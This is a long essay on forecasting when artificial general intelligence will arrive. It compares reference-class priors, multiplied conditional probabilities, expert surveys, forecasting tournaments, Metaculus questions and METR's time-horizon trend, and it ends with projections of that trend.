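In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. More than 1,300 forecasters had together given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% on that definition but thought exam results showed too little about real work to matter much for policy. Kay made the same complaint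 about Tetlock's questions.

Vague definitions can even leave people unsure whether the event has happened. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems already count as AGI, but many people disagree.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that forecasters have no reliable way to arrive at this number, so governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of it. Kay and King would go further and consider the number meaningless. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often larger ones should come. Nobody has a similar set of past cases or a theory to calculate from for extinction by AI.

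A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. Telling the two apart by their Brier scores would take around a trillion forecasts. Yet the second forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

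This is a serious problem for forecasts of extinction, but it matters less for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 50%, they disagree by enough that their records on similar questions can help show whose forecast to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think that a forecaster's success with past milestones is evidence of how well they will predict the next ones.

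### Whether AGI needs new ideas

If existing methods are enough for AGI, the remaining work is mostly building bigger data centres, collecting data and fixing faults. AGI would then be more like the Moon landing than a cure for the common cold. Its arrival would still be hard to predict, but the wheel argument would hardly apply, because AGI wouldn't depend on a concept that is still unknown.

AI researchers disagree about this. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach. Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough about how minds create explanations, although he thought a single idea might be enough. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement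 of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of the researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, seems to think that no breakthrough is missing. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Companies can plan for the chips and the money. Neither Amodei nor LeCun is neutral, because each has a business that depends on his being right.

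Much of the dispute is about how AI systems learn. Sceptics point out that a teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, while self-driving cars have needed millions of miles of practice. They infer that current methods can't cope with real novelty, which is a large part of a scientist's job. Their opponents reply that AI doesn't have to learn as people do, just as aeroplanes don't have to flap their wings. An AI that learns slowly can still replace a worker if it gets enough practice, and driverless taxis already carry passengers. One sceptic answered in late 2025 that these taxis operated only in chosen areas and had staff to help them remotely.

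The taxis are evidence that a system can do a useful job without learning as quickly as a person, but they are weaker evidence about jobs where practice is scarce or mistakes are costly. An AI system can play a million games of Go against itself overnight, but it can't get that much practice teaching children to swim.

"New ideas" can also mean very different things. AI researchers have some every year. In 2024, for example, companies began to release language models trained to reason at length before answering, which made them much better at maths and programming. If AGI needs three or four more ideas of that size, a forecaster can estimate how long they will take from how often similar ones have appeared. But she has almost no record to go on if it needs something like Deutsch's philosophical breakthrough. The 2025 survey doesn't show which is more likely, because people who think scaling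 up isn't enough may disagree about how much else is missing.

She can still combine the two possibilities. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that existing methods are enough for AGI. If they are, she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and if it needs a breakthrough, a 10% chance. Her overall probability of AGI by 2036 is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

A supporter of the wheel argument would object to the 10%. If the forecaster agreed and refused to replace it with another number, she could say only that her overall credence was between 20% and 80%. This is much less precise, but she could still rule out both "almost certainly not by 2036" and "almost certainly by 2036". The supporter might also object to the 40%, since it is a guess about what future research will find.

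### A probability from years without success

Some forecasters avoid the dispute by leaving out everything they know about how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956. Each year she hears only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson uses "AGI" for computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, without costing more.

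He starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days, the rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. To apply this to AGI, a forecaster treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI, and a year without AGI takes the place of a sunrise. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* illustrates this with diagrams.

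Laplace's rule works badly here because it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast. These figures treat each year as one trial, and the estimate changes with the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance for the first ten years is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

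Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year. If she starts at 1/m and n years pass without success, her chance for the next year falls to 1/(m + n). To find the chance that the next k years all fail, she multiplies the yearly chances of failure:

(m+n−1)/(m+n) × (m+n)/(m+n+1) × … × (m+n+k−2)/(m+n+k−1)

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, so the chance of success within k years is

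1 − (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1).

Counting from 1956, people have been trying for about 70 years. If AGI has not arrived yet, the formula gives these results for the next ten:

| First-year chance | Chance of 70 years without AGI | Chance for the next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
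| 1/1,000 | 93% | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

All the differences in the last column come from the first-year chance. The 70 years of failure are strong evidence against starting at 1/2, because a wait that long was nearly sixty times as likely with a start of 1/300. But they favour 1/1,000 over 1/100 by only about 1.6 to 1. A forecaster therefore can't use the record of failure to choose between the lower values, although the chances they imply for the next decade differ by a factor of six.

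The failure to build AGI so far is also weak evidence that it is far away. Someone who gave AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year of work has since lowered her chance for a single year only to 1/370. If her forecast for the next decade is very low, the main reason is that she would have expected AGI to take centuries even before work began. With a first-year chance of 1/m, the rule gives even odds that the work takes longer than m − 1 years.

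Davidson chose his starting values by comparing AGI with reference classes, including one of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, which would suggest a first-year chance of about 1/76. But like a list of solved conjectures, this one leaves out unfinished cases. Davidson preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all the arguments for it fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more.

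Calendar years may also be a poor measure of effort. If the field is growing quickly, the next ten years will contain much more research than the 1960s did. With his central starting value, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

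A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* called the method useless because there was no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability for one. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread belief over possible dates. He also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, which gave much lower chances for the early years. After a few decades, though, their yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

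A bigger weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method does not account for how capable AI systems have become. In 2021, his calculation based on calendar years gave a 4% chance by 2036. The same calculation now gives 2.6%, almost entirely because fewer years are left. Advances in AI capabilities since 2021 could not have raised the figure. The method is therefore only a starting point for a forecast.

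Karnofsky uses it this way in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He estimated about a 50% chance that by 2060 AI would be able to automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Davidson's method gave about a 13% chance of AGI by then. To get from 13% to 50%, Karnofsky needs evidence about AI itself that is roughly seven times as probable if such AI is coming by 2060 as it is otherwise. He thinks this isn't an enormous burden of proof. Whether such evidence exists depends on what AI systems have done and how fast they are improving, both of which Davidson deliberately left out.

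### Multiplying ten conditions

A forecaster can also list everything that would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a much stricter kind of AGI. By 2043 it would have to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies would have to be using it on a large scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

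| Condition by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delay prompted by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
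| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities together gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expected stunning advances in AI by 2043 and thought AGI was likely eventually. Most of their list is about cost, factories and politics, so the 0.4% is compatible with a fairly high chance of AI that can do most office work, or of AGI that is too expensive to use widely.

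Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to list the remaining jobs, as the bicycle manufacturer does. But the first entry on their list is the missing idea, and they could say little about it except that nobody knew how to do it and progress was promising. A critic asked what the 60% meant, since existing algorithms might already be enough with unlimited computing power and time. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, replied that in 2023 people clearly lacked the algorithms and data, and that he and the critic might be assuming different amounts of computing power. So even the entry for the missing idea depended on how much hardware each of them assumed.

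Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions tends to give a low answer. If every condition had an 80% chance, the product would be 11%, and even at 90% each it would be 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this and said the method would be unfair if it overlooked other routes to the same result, or if it judged each condition on its own instead of assuming that the earlier ones had come true.

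Suppose the bicycle manufacturer thinks finding a new alloy and raising the money to use it each have a 30% chance. Multiplying these gives 9%, but investors will be much keener once the alloy exists. If that raises the chance of getting the money to 80%, the chance of both is 24%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this kind of dependence. For instance, they assumed that companies would build chip factories much faster in a world close to AGI. They also raised the risks of war and regulation in such a world, which lowered their estimate.

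Their critic thought they had still overlooked ways that success in one area could make up for failure in another. Very efficient software would need fewer chips, and AI that was good at research could help design robots. He compared their method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer for symmetrical quantities is 1 in 2. Sanders denied making this mistake, saying that each of their estimates was conditional on the ones before it.

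The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can easily check a conditional probability about a world that doesn't exist yet. The 16% for running costs affects the answer most, and it depends on how much computing power AGI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated this from the human brain, but allowed it to be ten thousand times higher or lower. The critic thought even that was too pessimistic, because computers already matched people at many visual tasks with far less computing power than the brain comparison implied. If costs were certain to fall far enough, the combined probability would rise from 0.4% to about 2.5%.

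Multiplying the probabilities of each step is still useful for finding out where people disagree. Two forecasters whose totals are 0.4% and 30% can compare their estimates step by step and may discover that they differ mostly about robots, which they couldn't tell from the totals.

### Acting without a reliable date

Kay and King recommend asking what is going on, telling a few realistic stories about how things might develop, and looking for plans that would work tolerably well in all of them. A government following this advice would not have to choose between 0.4% and 30%. In one story, a single company might build AGI in 2029, while in another, progress might stall for twenty years because nobody finds the missing idea. Hiring people who can test AI systems makes sense in both stories, but closing university departments because AI will soon replace their graduates makes sense only in the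 first, if at all.

This advice is sensible, but following it still requires judging how likely the stories are. Nobody can prepare for every story a novelist could write, so someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. They also have to decide how much to spend on a plan that helps only if AGI comes early. A minister who spends £10 million on such a plan but refuses to spend £10 billion has judged how likely early AGI is, much as the health ministry did with the cold cure.

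Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the danger. A reader commented below their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

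Some forecasters accept probabilities but think a single date is misleading. Suppose a ministry gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 35% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. Its median date is in the 2030s, but a plan that works only if AGI arrives in the 2030s would probably fail. The ministry also can't pick the date it likes best just because experts consider it possible, and if it waits until they agree, it may be too late to do much. It might reasonably spend more on the early dates than their probability alone would justify, because they leave the least time to prepare.

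Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Suppose a five-year training programme would be worth £100 million if it finished before AGI arrived and nothing otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives first, the programme is worth £80 million on average, which is more than a one-year programme worth £60 million that is certain to finish in time.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later hospitals were still hiring them. A hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of staff and could not have quickly fixed the shortage, because radiologists take many years to train. Hospitals could instead keep training radiologists and teach them to use AI, with little downside whether Hinton was right or wrong about the date.

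## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI milestones

Leading AI researchers had named dates too early before Hinton. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In a 1965 book, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This was a forecast of AGI under a strict definition, and by 1985 it was plainly wrong.

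In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. The experts' dates were similar to everyone else's and to those in predictions that had already failed. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites a 2012 study as evidence that experts' long-range AI predictions were no more accurate than the public's. If this is Armstrong and Sotala's study, the article overstates the result. They compared the predicted dates, many of which were still in the future, so nobody could yet say whose were more accurate.

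People who publish a date for human-level AI are probably more enthusiastic about the subject than their colleagues. Surveying everyone on a list can reduce this selection bias, although some of them won't answer.

### What AI researchers expect

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups of researchers when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

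AI Impacts, which has run a larger series of surveys since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". According to the instructions quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, respondents should ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They must also assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, as AI Impacts explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

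Some respondents get a different question, about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave, which came out in September 2026 but used answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that wave, compares its date for every task with those from the earlier waves:

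| Wave | Researchers | 50% chance of every task by | 50% chance of every occupation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the wait experts expected for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came after AI Impacts ran the second wave of its survey in the summer of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Between the first two waves, the expected date for machines that can do every task had hardly changed, and the date for machines that can do every occupation had moved 26 years later.

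The last two columns contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. In the latest wave it is 56 years later. But AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, so individual researchers may have been consistent even though the group was not.

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people answering about occupations first had to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and to name a job they thought would be among the last. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may well have given later dates than people thinking about tasks in general.

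The gap between the dates researchers give for tasks and for occupations is about three times as large as the change in the task date since 2016, so it would be unwise to quote 2042 as the date AI researchers expect AGI. The change between survey waves is more informative, because AI Impacts kept most of the wording the same. Since 2022, researchers have moved their dates earlier by 17 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations.

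AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks some people for the year by which the chance will reach 50% (the fixed-probabilities framing) and others for the chance by a stated year (the fixed-years framing). Both framings are about the same beliefs, but people's answers tend to imply later dates under the fixed-years framing.

The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, the median respondent expected to wait 100 years for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, but the averaged curve took 122 years to reach 50%. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, published by AI Impacts (2024), pooled the questions about tasks and occupations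 and gave a date of about 2073, 26 years later than the usual headline figure of 2047.

The researchers who answered may not be typical either. AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Staff at these companies may know more about the newest systems, but they also have a financial interest in AI's success, so it is unclear whether including more of them would make the predicted dates more accurate.

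### When small changes in wording matter most

Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Philip Tetlock, asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times smaller.

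AI Impacts has faced similar criticism over its questions about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking about the chance of extinction in this way encourages people to take it seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that respondents answered two such questions, drawn from four versions, and that in 2023 the medians were 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a single wording. But all four versions asked for a percentage, and the institute's experiment suggests that the form of the answer may matter more than the wording.

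Forecast dates for AGI are probably less fragile than estimates of very small probabilities. A researcher choosing between 2040 and 2090 has some idea of what fifty years of research can do, but hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten million.

### Milestones that researchers have already reached

Respondents to the 2016 survey also predicted dates for smaller milestones, some of which can now be checked. They expected AI to write a high-school essay that would earn a high mark by about 2026. ChatGPT could probably do this by the end of 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

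But the same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a typical shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could. Their forecasts were too pessimistic by a few years for essays and by about 25 years for the Putnam. These are only three of more than thirty milestones, so they can't show whether the researchers were more often too optimistic or too pessimistic. They do show that the same group can underestimate progress in writing and mathematics while overestimating it in robotics.

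### The 2022 tournament

Surveys usually collect quick answers from people who gain nothing by being right. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 specialists, some of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

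One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils have two days to solve six problems. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Their median dates were 2035 and 2030, respectively. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

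The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the specialists' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, about as bad as Fermi's 10% for the chain reaction. The specialists gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is only weak evidence in the specialists' favour.

In its 2025 report on the tournament's accuracy, the institute also looked at three tests for language models, covering school-competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long passages. Across these and the Olympiad, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the specialists 24.6%. These results strengthen the evidence that both groups expected too little progress, but less than four independent mistakes would, because anyone who underestimates how fast language models improve will probably be wrong on all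 four questions.

The superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy but did worst on the AI questions, perhaps because they assumed that things would stay roughly as they were. That assumption is usually right in politics, where most governments survive the year and most borders don't move, but AI was changing unusually fast. Across all resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

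### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the spring of 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters.

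A headline can easily omit that assumption. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and thinks half of that chance falls before 2050, her probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. She won't reach 50% until some later year. A panel's medians don't multiply this neatly, but its unconditional date must also be later than 2050.

In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2081. They seem to have moved a long way since then, but the two questions differ. In the tournament, they predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, without assuming that it would arrive this century.

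A single median also hides how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives an example from the panel's 2025 answers. The experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. The two groups can't both be well calibrated on questions like this.

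The panel's early record resembles the tournament's. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert expected far too little progress. The experts were still less sceptical than the public. Portfolio reports that they expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

One of the panel's best-known results was partly a misunderstanding. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each was the closest match. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, when the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose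 it.

Suppose an expert is sure that 23% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and 77% the moderate one. She would answer 23%, yet give the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. The closest scenario may also be a poor match. Someone who expected less progress than any of the scenarios described would still have had to favour the slow one.

Critics on an online forum, including a blogger called titotal, pointed this out. The institute corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now also says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The 23% therefore can't be compared with the probabilities in other forecasts, but the correction doesn't show that the experts expect slower progress than readers first thought.

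### Metaculus

Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time. By 26 July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the "first general AI system" would arrive. Their median was October 2032, compared with about 2031 in early 2025. The median for a second question, about "weakly general AI", was August 2028, compared with roughly 2027 for much of 2025. Both medians moved later while AI was improving quickly, whereas the dates in the researchers' surveys had been moving earlier.

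Forecast dates naturally move somewhat later when a year passes without the event. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, as in the simplest model of mathematical conjectures, its median date stays the same number of years away, so it moves one year later for each year the event doesn't happen. This roughly fits the harder Metaculus question, whose median was about six years away in early 2025 and again in July 2026. On balance, progress over those eighteen months seems to have been about what the forecasters expected.

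The details of the questions may also make the forecast dates later. To count as the first general AI system, a single system has to perform well in a long conversation with expert judges, pass exams in many subjects, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot's hands. The easier question requires the system to learn a video game within a limited amount of play. An AI company could build a system that does most office work without ever training it to play the game or assemble the model car. The questions would then stay open even though many people thought AGI had arrived.

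### Who decides whether AGI has arrived

Metaculus uses a list of tests to decide whether AGI has arrived, the panel uses a vote of its members, and the 2022 tournament uses the opinion of one philosopher. A list of tests is the clearest standard, but it can leave out what people care about. A vote can take everything into account, but forecasters then have to predict how their colleagues will use the word "AGI" as well as what AI will be able to do.

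People already use the term AGI differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a 2026 survey in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

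The first three groups add up to 66%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will come within five years. The sample is small, and some of them may have answered carelessly. Their dates may also be wrong, but at least a few specialists apparently see no contradiction in giving a date to an idea nobody has had yet, which is impossible according to the wheel argument.

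The outcomes so far reveal very little about how well researchers forecast AI milestones. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. Machines could not do this by then, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 1% would have scored only slightly better, and the outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under that forecast as under the 10% one. Forecasts with a median of 2042 cannot be seriously tested until the 2030s.

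### Whether the errors run in one direction

Unlike Simon, who was too optimistic, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Since about 2016, the known errors in forecasts about language and mathematics have mostly been underestimates too. The errors known so far are not a fair sample, so they don't show that experts now generally underestimate AI.

As with older technology forecasts, a count of errors leaves out events that haven't happened yet. Suppose that in 2022 someone predicted twenty milestones for 2035, and five have arrived by 2026. A count made in 2026 would find five errors, all too pessimistic, even if ten of the other predictions later prove too optimistic. This partly explains the surprise about the Putnam, since until 2050 a forecast for that year can only be proved wrong by the milestone arriving early.

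Questions with a near deadline avoid this problem, because a forecast of the chance that something happens by 2025 can be scored at the end of 2025 whether or not it happens. The tournament's Olympiad forecast had such a deadline, so it is better evidence of pessimism than the Putnam date.

Forecasters surveyed by the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, did better on such questions. The project collected their forecasts for 2025 in advance, and *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares them with the results. The median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. The participants' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so they were far from typical. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, while the tournament's forecasters were looking three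 years ahead.

Forecasters don't inevitably underestimate progress on benchmarks. Those who expected fast progress forecast 2025 fairly well, while those who expected slow progress did badly. That is some reason to give more weight to the first group's other forecasts, but how much more depends on whether accuracy about benchmarks predicts accuracy about AGI.

### From benchmarks to AGI

There is a good argument that a surprise on one AI milestone should change a forecaster's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 10% chance to a "fast" view of AI progress and 90% to a "slow" one. Olympiad gold by 2025 had a 30% chance on the fast view and a 2% chance on the slow one. Once AI systems win gold, her probability for the fast view should rise from 10% to about 63%, by Bayes's theorem. If AGI by 2040 has a 60% chance on the fast view and 15% on the slow one, her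 probability of AGI by 2040 should rise from about 20% to 43%. A forecaster who was badly surprised by the medal but didn't change her AGI date would need to explain why.

She might have a good explanation. The calculation assumes that whatever speeds up progress in mathematics also brings AGI closer. Simon thought a chess champion was an important step towards general intelligence, but when Deep Blue finally won, it could only play chess. Mathematics also suits computers better than most work does, because a program can check many answers automatically and practise on millions of problems. If AGI depends on something else, such as learning from little experience, the medal could have come in 2025 or 2035 without changing when AGI arrives. On that view, the medal would have left the probability of AGI by 2040 at 20%.

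The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks. IBM built Deep Blue for one game, while the systems that reached gold in 2025 were versions of general language models, which also write programs and answer questions about law and medicine. Their success is better evidence about AI's ability to do other intellectual work than Deep Blue's victory was. It is still poor evidence about physical tasks such as folding laundry, which the AI Impacts definition covers and the institute's does not.

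The tournament can't settle the argument, because the institute found no clear difference in views about the long-term risks between the participants who did best on the resolved questions and those who did worst. If the more accurate forecasters had held different views, those views would have deserved more weight. Someone who was surprised by the benchmarks should probably still move her AGI date closer, but how far depends on how much of the remaining work she thinks the benchmarks measure.

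## Measured trends in AI capability as a basis for forecasts

A forecaster can measure how capable AI models were each year and extend the trend, instead of asking researchers for their opinions. Like Farmer and Lafond when they forecast solar panel prices, she doesn't have to know which inventions will keep the trend going. If AI improves as steadily as solar panel prices fell, she may be able to say roughly when a model will reach a given level of capability, even if reaching it takes an idea nobody has had yet.

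Forecasters can track progress in solar panels by their price, but AI capability has no obvious unit. Most tests are also too easy for strong models or too hard for weak ones, so they can't measure progress over more than a few years.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed measuring AI capability in units of time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

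They collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out a file by its name, and the longest took 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models failed more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people take on the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task takes people exactly h, the bracket is 0, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success.

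A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. It therefore could not be relied on to finish an hour-long task. This spread is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

They then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

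How long a task takes depends on who does it. On some of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers. If all the human times were ten times too long, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Any given horizon would then arrive 3.3 doublings later, which is nearly two years at seven months per doubling.

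### Extending the line

Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour today. After 24 months, its successor's horizon will be 2^(24/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in months:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 3.4 | 10.8 hours |
| Four months | 6 | 64 hours |

The first result is a long working day, and the second is more than a week and a half of work. After four years, they would be 116 hours (about three weeks of work) and 4,096 hours (about two years of work).

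Published projections differ because they use different doubling times. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newsletter *Understanding AI* used a doubling time of six or seven months and projected month-long tasks in 2028. The blog post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used a doubling time of four months and projected them by the end of 2027.

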